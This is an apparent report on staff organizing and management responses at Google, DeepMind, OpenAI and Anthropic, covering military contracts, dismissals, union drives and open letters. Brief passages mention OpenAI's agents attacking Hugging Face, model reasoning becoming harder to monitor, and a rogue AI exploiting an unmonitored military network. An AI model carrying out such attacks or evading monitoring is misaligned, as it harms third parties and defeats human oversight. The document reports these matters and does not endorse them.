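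JS Tan told Smith that the publicity forced Google to give in over Maven. Giving in also cost Google little, since the contract was reportedly worth about $9 million at first and the company had more than $110 billion in yearly revenue, although its sales staff hoped for much more later. Google's withdrawal did not end the program, which the military has reportedly used for targeting in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

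Google's decision to drop the Maven contract in 2018, under pressure from staff, still hurt its standing at the Pentagon eight years later. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety there until June 2026, quotes a New York Times report that some officials hesitated to rely on Google because of that decision. An executive who wanted government customers had good reason to prevent staff from forcing Google out of another contract.

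### The walkout and its organizers

On 1 November 2018 about 20,000 Google employees, a fifth of the workforce, walked out of offices around the world. A week earlier The New York Times had reported that Google paid Andy Rubin, the creator of Android, $90 million when he left, although the company had found an allegation of sexual misconduct against him credible. Rubin denied the allegation. The organizers demanded, among other things, a public report on harassment, an employee representative on the board, and an end to forced arbitration, which kept employees' harassment claims out of court. Google ended forced arbitration for sexual harassment claims within a week and for all employment disputes the following March, but it didn't put an employee on the board.

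In April 2019 two of the organizers told colleagues that managers had retaliated against them. Claire Stapleton, a marketing manager at YouTube, said she had learned that she would lose half her team, and that Google reversed this only after she hired a lawyer. Meredith Whittaker, who ran a research group and had co-founded the AI Now Institute, said she would have to give up her work on AI ethics to stay at the company. Google denied retaliating and said it often reorganized teams and changed assignments. Both women left that summer. If Whittaker's account is right, Google clearly sidelined her.

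Staff won again that spring, when Google dissolved an outside council set up to advise it on AI ethics about a week after announcing it and before it had met. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Because Google dissolved the whole council instead of removing only her, it also lost an outside check on its AI work.

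### Less openness in 2019

Google had been unusually open with its employees. They could read a large share of its internal documents, argue on thousands of mailing lists and question the founders at a weekly all-staff meeting called TGIF. That openness also helped organizers find out about projects such as Maven and reach colleagues they had never met.

In 2019 Google warned staff that they could be fired for opening documents marked "need to know" without permission. In August it published guidelines that discouraged a "raging debate over politics or the latest news story" at work. In October employees found that Google was adding a tool to their browsers that would flag calendar invitations sent to more than 100 people. Some suspected it was meant to catch organizers. Google denied this and said the tool would only reduce unwanted invitations.

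In November 2019, Pichai cut the TGIF staff meeting from weekly to monthly and limited it to products and business strategy. He blamed "a coordinated effort" to share the discussions with outsiders. Discussions had leaked before. During an August 2018 meeting about a censored search engine for China, a New York Times reporter posted executives' remarks on Twitter as they spoke. Pichai also said that only about a quarter of staff now took part in a given week, down from 80 percent a decade earlier.

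### The dismissals of late 2019

On 25 November 2019 Google fired four employees, some of whom had protested against its work for the US border agency. Google said they had repeatedly broken its data security rules by searching for colleagues' documents and calendars and sharing what they found. The four said they had looked only at material open to everyone, and that Google was punishing them for organizing. In December it also fired Kathryn Spiers, a security engineer who had written a browser notice that reminded colleagues of their right to organize when they visited the website of a consulting firm known for helping employers resist unions.

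A year later the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labor law, issued a complaint accusing Google of illegally monitoring and questioning employees and illegally firing Spiers and one of the four. The board later took up the other three cases. In early 2022 a judge ordered Google to hand over documents about "Project Vivian", which a company lawyer had described as an effort to persuade employees that "unions suck". Google settled with the workers that year on private terms, so no court decided whose account was right.

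The judge's order is strong evidence that managers were working against unions, and it doesn't depend on the fired workers' testimony. The cases also show that restricting access to information can restrict organizing. Once Google had forbidden employees to open certain documents, an employee who opened them to research a project she wanted to protest gave the company a reason to fire her that was unrelated to the protest.

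### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied bias and other harms from AI systems. In late 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google didn't meet her conditions she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work.

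Gebru's dispute began as one researcher's complaint, but it soon became organized pressure when nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter that supported her and asked for an explanation and a commitment to research integrity. Pichai apologized for how the episode had made some employees feel, and Google promised to change how it reviewed papers, but it didn't bring her back. In January 2021 several hundred employees founded the Alphabet Workers Union, which doesn't have majority support.

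Mitchell had used a script to search her own email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. In February 2021, after suspending her for five weeks, Google fired her for moving confidential files outside the company. As before, the offense involved the handling of information, and the employee had been gathering material to criticize Google.

### The sit-ins over Project Nimbus

By 2024 Google was responding to protest much more harshly. On 16 April employees held sit-ins at its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to demand an end to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud and AI services to the Israeli government. Google fired about 28 people that week and more in the following days. According to the newsletter HR NEWS, the protest group No Tech for Apartheid puts the total at about 50.

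Google said that everyone it fired had been directly involved in disrupting its buildings and had made other employees feel unsafe. Some of the fired workers said that many of those fired had never entered the offices, and Clarissa Redwine, Tan's co-author, told Smith that Google had fired even bystanders. If she is right, this is the clearest case of Google firing people over a protest they hadn't joined. The workers complained to the labor board, which hasn't publicly reported an outcome. Google kept the contract, and Pichai told the remaining staff that the office was no place to "debate politics".

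Some staff still spoke out after the dismissals. Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who resigned in October 2026, told Democracy Now! that she first heard of Nimbus because Google had fired people for protesting against it, according to HR NEWS. London had no movement at the time, and she wore a Palestine hoodie to the office because she didn't know what else to do. She later joined the union effort and helped organize a demonstration. In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. In August 2024, TIME reported that they had received no meaningful response.

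### The weapons pledge and the Pentagon deal

In 2018 Google staff won a promise that the company would not build weapons or abusive surveillance tools. Google deleted that promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. By March 2026 Google was supplying AI agents to the Pentagon's workforce of three million for unclassified work.

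Turner tried to stop the next step, a deal to let the military use Google's Gemini models on classified networks. His campaign combined organizing with the quiet persuasion that Neel Nanda recommends. In February 2026 he posted a message in an internal channel and privately contacted the people who reacted to it with a heart, because he understood that Google frowned on organizing in large channels. Within a day or two about 250 employees had signed his petition to Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist. Turner had decided that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary engineers quit but needed to keep Dean. He also thought managers could break up a larger group of senior researchers by offering some of them big bonuses to stay.

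Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, and Turner recruited 8 of the 18 DeepMind employees who also signed it. According to the Times report that Turner quotes, the brief made some officials more reluctant to rely on Google. So Turner may have slowed the deal by worrying those officials rather than by convincing his own managers.

Senior managers assured Turner that Google would never sign a deal without firm limits, and his memo arguing that it would did not persuade them. He then used vacation days to write a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a review body. Executives could have overruled this body, but Google would have had to tell its AI staff each year about any such decisions. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy employees evaluate the proposal. They passed him on to junior colleagues, who said an answer would take months, but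 he never received one. More than 600 employees then signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. In late April, Turner learned from a chat group that Google had signed a deal. A spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had been receptive to his ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*.

In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner says Google ignored him but doesn't say that it punished him. He asks what influence employees can claim to be protecting if they couldn't win one binding limit in a case this clear. But he also reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an internal ethics review. The review seems to have achieved what petitions and memos couldn't in the case of the Pentagon deal, perhaps because a single drone project was easier to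 give up than the Pentagon's general business.

### The union drive at DeepMind

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. A year later, 98 percent of the union's DeepMind members who voted supported asking for recognition, which would oblige the company to negotiate with the union. The published figures don't include the number of votes. One employee told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026) that the company had ignored two petitions with hundreds of signatures and answered questions at all-staff meetings with lines from its communications team.

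The organizers wanted Google to end its military work for the United States and Israel, restore the 2018 promise, create an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds. They also discussed "research strikes", in which staff would stop improving Gemini while continuing other work, but none has taken place.

DeepMind refused to recognize the union voluntarily but agreed to talks at Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. The Croatian site tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu* reports that DeepMind promised employees that joining a union wouldn't affect how it treated them. A DeepMind researcher of Palestinian descent has claimed in a legal case that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its work for Israel. Google disputes the claim.

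After the talks failed, the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that rules on union recognition, to approve a ballot on 12 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a union official's complaint that managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. Days after new rules gave unions more access to workplaces, Google separately agreed to let another union, Prospect, speak to its British staff, according to Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*.

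This is a milder response than the American protesters got in 2019 and 2024. The difference is probably due in part to the law and in part to the organizers' behavior, since they haven't occupied any offices.

A contract dispute in autumn 2026 allows a small comparison of private and public complaints. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, formally objected in September to the clause banning criticism for life, and said that nothing changed. On 21 October he and Liguori, who had both resigned, made the clause public. Dozens of staff then discussed it on an internal channel, some posting a "1984" emoji. Nine days later an executive told staff that Google wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave, and in early November the company said it had removed the lifetime ban from contracts for new hires. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence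 Criticism* notes that existing contracts stayed the same. Google may already have been reviewing the wording, but the timing suggests that publicity prompted the changes.

### Other causes of the change

Google said it cut its all-staff meetings because of leaks, but leaks are hard to separate from organizing. Protesters often depended on them, as when the Maven letter reached the press. A manager who sincerely wanted to stop leaks could still make organizing harder.

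Alphabet, Google's parent company, grew from about 80,000 employees at the end of 2017 to nearly 119,000 two years later. A company of that size would probably have restricted access to its documents eventually, even with a contented staff. Growth can also weaken a petition, because the same number of signatures represents a smaller share of employees. According to Antena 3, the roughly 600 people who signed the April 2026 letter were about 0.3 percent of nearly 195,000 employees. The Maven signatories made up a share about fifteen times as large.

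The job market worsened for most of Google's staff after interest rates rose, and Alphabet announced 12,000 layoffs in January 2023. Tan told Smith that executives across the industry were already tired of activism, and that the end of cheap credit led to a wider crackdown. He makes an exception for the engineers who build frontier models, whose skills companies still compete for. This competition, which Kahn (2026) described in June in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, may be why DeepMind treats its organizers with some care.

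New executives had different priorities. Thomas Kurian replaced Greene at Google Cloud soon after the Maven decision and set out to win large business and government customers. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, gave up their management jobs in December 2019, about a week after the first dismissals.

Politics is the strongest rival explanation for Google's return to military work. Turner writes that the Pentagon gave AI contractors 180 days in January 2026 to accept "any lawful use" of their products, and that it punished Anthropic for refusing. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon made deals comparable to Google's, according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. Most of them had never faced a staff revolt as large as Google's in 2018, so Google would probably have dropped its pledge even if its employees had never organized.

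None of these pressures explains Project Vivian, and the layoffs and the Pentagon's ultimatum came too late to have caused the 2019 rules. Resentment of organizing probably affected Google's internal rules and its readiness to fire people much more than it affected what Google sold to the military.

### Whether researchers who didn't organize lost access

According to the backlash argument, people who take no part in organizing will suffer too. In one sense this happened at Google, where every employee lost the weekly meeting and some freedom to read other teams' documents. But these losses fell on the whole company, whereas Nanda worries that managers will single out safety researchers.

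The Ethical AI team comes closest to a test of whether organizing cost Google staff their influence. After Gebru left, Google put the team's researchers under a new head, Marian Croak, and several later resigned. But in May 2021 Croak said that Google would double the number of people working on AI ethics, to about 200. A company can enlarge a team while giving it less freedom, and Reuters had reported in December 2020 that Google researchers needed an extra review for papers on sensitive topics and that managers had asked some of them to "strike a positive tone". The protest over Gebru's departure can't have caused that review, which was in force before she left.

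Researchers who work on catastrophic risk seem to have done better. DeepMind's main team for this work wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and by another 37 percent so far that year, so it had nearly doubled in less than two years. The sit-ins and the 2024 dismissals happened during that period. DeepMind was a separate organization until it merged with Google's other main AI lab in 2023, and that separation may have shielded its safety staff from the suspicion that followed the American protests.

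Team size is a poor measure of trust, though. Nobody outside Google knows whether managers invited DeepMind's safety researchers to fewer launch meetings after Turner's petition. The policy staff who never answered him may have been busy, or may have seen him as a troublemaker. For comparison, there is no public case of a colleague who sent a similar proposal without having organized anything.

### Military work and catastrophic risk

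Most staff protests at Google concerned how customers use its technology. Managers could meet these demands by giving up a contract, as they did with Maven, and go on building the same models. Slowing AI development would be a much larger concession, because Google would risk falling behind its rivals. Staff who want a slowdown are therefore likely to win fewer concessions than the Maven protesters did.

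Staff who organize over AI safety might have an easier time in other ways. Protests about Israel divide colleagues, and Google justified the 2024 dismissals partly by saying that employees felt threatened. Executives have been more receptive to concern about catastrophic risk. Hassabis, now DeepMind's chairman, supported Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace in September 2026, according to IBTimes UK, though Google kept its classified contract.

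Some of those involved see military use and AI safety as one problem. Turner argues that a model on an isolated military network would be a tempting place for a rogue AI, because Google can't read the model's reasoning there and the military has no staff trained to do so. Kirsch told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for classified work and for developing superintelligence safely, according to Știrile ProTV's *Val de demisii la Google din cauza contractelor militare pentru inteligența artificială*. Both men would want an independent body with access to what Google deploys, and many people in the safety community want the same.

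Liguori disagrees with that community about the source of the danger. According to HR NEWS, she is concerned about "a specific human choice" to put AI systems into war without limits, and she thinks that talk of rogue models lets executives avoid responsibility. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) quotes her resignation letter, in which she wrote that she no longer expected the technology to do more good than harm and called racing to deploy AI agents now "a terrible idea". She therefore disagrees about the cause of the danger, not about whether to slow down. One of the organizers told Steinhorn that American employees care more about existential risk than about military contracts, but that concern about existential risk might be enough to start a union movement of their own.

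## Staff letters at AI companies and how managers answered them

Apart from the 2023 letter that helped bring Sam Altman back, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic began writing joint letters much later than Google staff did. Since May 2024, staff at these three companies and Meta have mostly won concessions that were easy for their employers to make. Executives went ahead with the military contracts that staff opposed, and in July 2026 several executives signed the largest letter themselves. Many signatories protected themselves by withholding their names or leaving the company first, so the small number of reported reprisals is weaker evidence that signing is safe than it seems.

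| Action | Request | Signatories | Current staff and names | Executives' answer | What changed | Reprisal for signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI exit agreements, May 2024 | Stop tying vested equity to silence | No letter; former staff and press reports | Mostly former staff | Altman "genuinely embarrassed" | OpenAI dropped the term and released most former staff | Not applicable |
| DeepMind letter, May 2024 | End military contracts | About 200 | All current | No meaningful response by August 2024 | Nothing known | None public |
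| "A Right to Warn", June 2024 | Four protections for critics | 13 | 5 current, 1 of them named | OpenAI praised "rigorous debate"; Google declined to comment | No company is known to have adopted all four | None public |
| Court brief on OpenAI's for-profit plan, April 2025 | Protect the nonprofit's control | 12 | All former | OpenAI defended its plans | OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control | None public |
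| "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026 | Refuse two military uses | Nearly 900 by March | All current, about half named | No joint refusal | Both companies made Pentagon deals | None public |
| Letter to Sundar Pichai, April 2026 | Refuse classified military work | More than 600 | All current | No public concession | Google signed a classified deal | None public |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | US help in building tools to slow AI | 1,134 at launch, 1,386 by autumn | Nearly all current, about three quarters named | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Nothing that employers had to do | None public |

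### The exit agreements at OpenAI

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity that vests, or becomes theirs, as they stay at the company. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing staff had to choose between signing an aggressive non-disparagement agreement and risking the loss of their vested equity, according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*. The agreement had no end date and barred signers from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left that spring, although he expected to lose equity he valued at about $1.7 million.

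Altman said that he was "genuinely embarrassed", that he hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within a week of the first report, the company was telling former employees that it released them from their promise not to disparage it, unless the promise was mutual.

The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreement is the clearest available comparison of private and public requests, because people made both about the same document within a few weeks. Documents that Vox published showed departing employees asking for more time or questioning the terms, and OpenAI staff reminding them that refusing to sign could affect their equity. Kokotajlo's refusal protected his own right to speak but left everyone else's agreement in place. OpenAI gave way within days of the press reporting the terms.

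Altman explained part of this differently, saying that OpenAI had already spent about a month revising its exit paperwork. If so, private objections, perhaps including Kokotajlo's, had some effect before the press reports, which then made OpenAI move faster and help people who had already signed.

The case is also better evidence about publicity than about organizing, because nobody circulated a petition and Kokotajlo, who took the largest known risk, had already given up his access to the company. OpenAI lost almost nothing by dropping a threat it had never carried out, whereas keeping it would have worried every employee who might one day want to leave and every recruit who read the news. A demand to delay a model doesn't create the same pressure, because it isn't about protecting the whole workforce's savings.

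Still, other AI companies have also eased limits on criticism. Anthropic said that summer that it had begun removing non-disparagement terms from its severance agreements. Google made concessions on DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism only after Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori published the clause.

### "A Right to Warn"

The 2024 letter from OpenAI and DeepMind staff came out a couple of weeks after the exit agreements became public. Only five of its thirteen signatories still worked at the companies they were criticizing. Four of them were anonymous OpenAI employees, according to NBC Washington's *Current and former OpenAI employees warn of AI's ‘serious risks'*. Kokotajlo said they feared retaliation, as reported in Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024). The fifth was Neel Nanda of DeepMind, the only current employee to give his name.

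The signatories asked AI companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid people to criticize the company over risks
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and others
- a culture that tolerates open criticism
- no retaliation against employees who go public after internal channels fail

They argued that ordinary whistleblower law wouldn't protect them, because it covers illegal conduct, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

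OpenAI replied that "rigorous debate is crucial" and that it was proud of its safety record, but it granted nothing specific. The company had already conceded most of the first demand in May, so it is hard to find anything the letter itself won inside OpenAI. Axios' *Open letters can't slow AI's juggernaut* (2024) predicted that the letter would be as ineffectual as the 2023 public call for a six-month pause in AI development, because companies had already committed tens of billions of dollars to building AI faster. But companies would give up much less by protecting whistleblowers than by pausing, and the signatories' published list gave lawmakers demands they couldn't have got from a private memo to Altman.

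Two months later Kokotajlo told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. He had left in April and said that his worries about the company's culture began before November 2023, so what he described probably started well before the letter and was not a backlash to it.

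Nanda does not appear to have been punished for signing. Two years later he was still at Google, as a staff research scientist. But Google had little reason to take offence, since most of the signatories and nearly all of their specific complaints came from OpenAI. The signatories also asked companies to protect critics, a much milder request than to stop building AGI. Nanda's later advice against public statements concerned people who wanted a ban, so it did not contradict his signing the letter.

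### Letters about military use

In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use of its models, staff at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

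An executive may be willing to refuse a contract but afraid that a rival will take it, and the organizers were trying to solve this problem, which private persuasion can't easily do. "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in," the signatories wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They argued that this tactic worked only while nobody knew where the others stood, and that a public list would make this known.

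The number of signers grew quickly, from nearly 50 OpenAI employees and 175 Google employees in The Decoder's early coverage to 93 and 573 by 28 February, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). Diop reported in *Google and OpenAI Employees Sign Letter Backing Anthropic in Pentagon Standoff* that about half the signers withheld their names from the public list, and that the organizers checked that every signer was a current employee.

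Employees of the rival companies went on cooperating while their chief executives quarreled, and some signed a court brief for Anthropic in a personal capacity. After OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the deal "safety theater". OpenAI's Sam Altman then said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, which Fortune (2026) read as a veiled reply to Amodei.

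Two months later Google's staff tried again on their own, with the letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. Its first 560 or so signatories included more than 20 directors, vice presidents and senior DeepMind researchers, according to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. Google signed the deal anyway. Support from senior staff evidently isn't enough when the company would have to turn down a large customer while its competitors accept the work.

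Neither the military letters nor Alex Turner's private proposal to Google's management led to a binding limit, so the letters aren't evidence that publicity is worse than quiet work. Nearly 900 people, about half of them under their own names, publicly opposed something their employers wanted, and none has publicly reported reprisal. That is more informative than support for a request that managers liked. However, signatories may have lost invitations or had their access narrowed, which they might not notice or want to discuss.

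### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signatory list in *Pacing the Frontier* on the evening of 28 July 2026, the day the petition to the US government came out. It had 867 named and 267 anonymous signatories, including 533 who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the total had reached 1,324 within a few days. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October put the number of OpenAI signatories at 394.

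Besides Amodei and Pachocki, the signatories included four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Meta's chief scientist in AI also signed. Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said that a time might come when "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement".

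The share of employees who signed is uncertain, but two estimates put it at 10 percent or less overall. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask, who divided the early signatures by the number of employees LinkedIn showed for each company, which is a rough guide to its size. He got 9.8 percent at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind, or about 4 percent overall. Jasmine Wang, a signatory, later guessed 8 to 10 percent of all staff at frontier companies, as quoted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

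The signing rate was highest at Anthropic, the company whose chief executive signed. His example may have encouraged staff to sign, or Anthropic may employ more people who already agreed with the letter.

### Why an endorsed letter says little about risk

Signing this letter didn't set anyone against an employer. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the letter does not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one. One OpenAI signatory said it was the first letter of its kind that seemed reasonable, because it asked the government for something the companies couldn't do by themselves.

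Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, nearly eight weeks before the letter appeared. The day after it appeared, Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Having helped with the wording, OpenAI was unlikely to punish staff for signing.

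Organizers who want a chief executive to sign a letter have to ask for something the executive already wants or doesn't mind, and this probably weakened the wording of this letter. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". He objected to phrases such as "emerging risks", which a reader could take to mean hacking incidents and a signatory could take to mean extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was right, because stronger wording would have lost signatures.

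Managers also learn much less from an employee's signature when their own chief executive has signed. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 percent of employees would someday campaign against the company, and that 60 percent of them sign any safety letter they see. If a letter attacks the company and only 1 percent of other employees sign it, about three quarters of the signatories are future campaigners, so a suspicious manager could use the list to identify them. If 7 percent of the others sign because the company has endorsed the letter, future campaigners make up less than a third of the signatories. The case against organizing depends on managers drawing conclusions from who takes part, and here they could conclude little.

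### Why it is still some evidence against a general backlash

Managers and their own safety staff signed a public list that said AI development might outrun our ability to control it. Pachocki and Chen joined a petition whose supporters included Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who called the competition between companies a "deadly race". Some people who argue against organizing fear that executives regard concern about catastrophic risk as disloyal in itself, but managers who thought so probably would not have signed.

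Employees also seem to have become less afraid, judging by the share who signed with their names. One of five current employees who signed in 2024 gave a name, compared with about half in February 2026 and about three quarters in July. The three letters asked for different things, so this may only mean that people are bolder when their bosses agree with them. And 267 people still signed anonymously on a letter that their companies were about to endorse. Some may have been worried about future employers, politicians or strangers on the internet.

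Several signatories later caused trouble for their companies. Jacob Coxon signed six weeks before he publicly resigned from Anthropic. Kirsch and Liguori signed before they published Google's contract clause. Wang, who is credited with the term "pacing" and whom OpenAI dismissed in October for disputed reasons, also signed. But so did more than 860 other named people, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's own head of safety, and a manager who treated signing a safety letter as a warning sign would have to hold it against them too.

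A better test would check, a year after the letter, whether signatories had received as many promotions and as much access to unreleased models as similar colleagues who didn't sign. The companies have the data for this. Google and Meta would be the most interesting to study, because their staff signed without the company endorsements that OpenAI and Anthropic gave. Outsiders can only note that no signatory has publicly said a manager punished them for signing this letter.

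### What the letters added to private requests

Executives were already privately asking the White House for much the same thing as the letter "Pacing the Frontier", so it didn't have to change their minds. It showed employees how many colleagues agreed with them, including people at rival companies. Nanda wrote that he was glad to see a consensus across the companies. Kokotajlo raised his estimate of the chance that the world would slow down, partly because of the letter. A private memo can't show employees how many colleagues agree, since nobody outside the discussion learns who supported it.

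Staff pressure can sometimes work without a formal letter. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal Slack messages to describe one such case, presumably Greg Brockman's decision to drop his planned political donation. As with the exit agreements, he could give way without delaying a product or losing a customer.

Former employees can also appeal to outside authorities. Fortune reported that in April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge for permission to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit, accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Some of them, including Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, another signatory of "A Right to Warn", then joined a public letter against OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. The following month, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI said that its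 nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general could have blocked the plan, so they probably mattered far more than the signatures. None of these former employees had any access to lose, and they were trying to persuade people outside OpenAI.

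## The OpenAI dismissals of 2024 and 2026 and the limits on contact with outside evaluators

No one who signed the large staff letters has reported being punished for it, but OpenAI has twice fired safety researchers during searches for leaks, two in April 2024 and three around 1 October 2026. The company accused all five of mishandling information. Four of them say they followed the norms of the time and that OpenAI had other motives. None of the four says OpenAI was punishing a petition, a coalition or a union drive, so the dismissals are better evidence about how safe the quieter alternatives are than about the risks of organizing.

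### Aschenbrenner and Izmailov

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov co-wrote a paper that OpenAI's Superalignment team published in December 2023. In April 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had fired them for allegedly leaking information. The company didn't say publicly what they were accused of leaking or to whom.

Aschenbrenner gave his version that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to AGI. He said he had sent it to three outside researchers for comment, which was normal at the company then, after checking it for sensitive details. When he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

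He thinks the document was a pretext. OpenAI had earlier given him a formal warning for sharing his memo about weak security with board members, and he said the company told him that the memo was the reason it was firing him instead of warning him again. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times in July 2024 that his concerns "did not lead to his separation".

Most of this account rests on Aschenbrenner's word. Nobody else who was present has publicly confirmed the questions he says OpenAI asked about the Superalignment team's loyalty and his own conduct during the board crisis. Izmailov has said almost nothing in public, so we can't assume his case was similar.

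Even if Aschenbrenner's account is entirely accurate, he wasn't organizing, since he wrote the memo and shared the document on his own. The loyalty questions are more relevant, because they would mean that OpenAI judged him partly by his team, and people who argue against organizing expect suspicion to spread that way.

### The three researchers dismissed in 2026

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni were closer to the center of OpenAI's safety work than most of their colleagues. They describe their jobs in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter of 8 October to the groups that oversee safety at the company. Korbak had helped find out why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor, and was the technical contact for METR when it examined the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, studied misaligned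 models and sought agreement among companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and coined the term "pacing", which "Pacing the Frontier" made famous.

All three had also criticized the industry or their employer in public. Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Balesni, identifying himself as an OpenAI employee, put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 10 percent. Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so, so he evidently thought open criticism was safe.

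### The leak investigation

On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made its reasoning harder to read. Within weeks an OpenAI official announced an internal investigation into the leak, according to The Wall Street Journal. Security investigators called in several employees, including Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

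Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to The Information. He opposed the kind of design that OpenAI wanted to keep secret, but METR had also hired him as a contractor to analyze OpenAI's logs of the July attack, so Korbak had a professional reason to talk to him. Balesni said that OpenAI had authorized him to discuss the proposal on readable reasoning with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

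### The reasons each side gives

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports Korbak's complaint that the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Balesni was similarly told that he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Both men say OpenAI's leaders also mentioned the disappearing messages.

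Wang said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access so she could help with recruiting, and the IT department didn't remove it when she asked nearly a year before her dismissal. Her phone mixed the executive's messages with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she says, she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to cut off her access. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what she did wrong.

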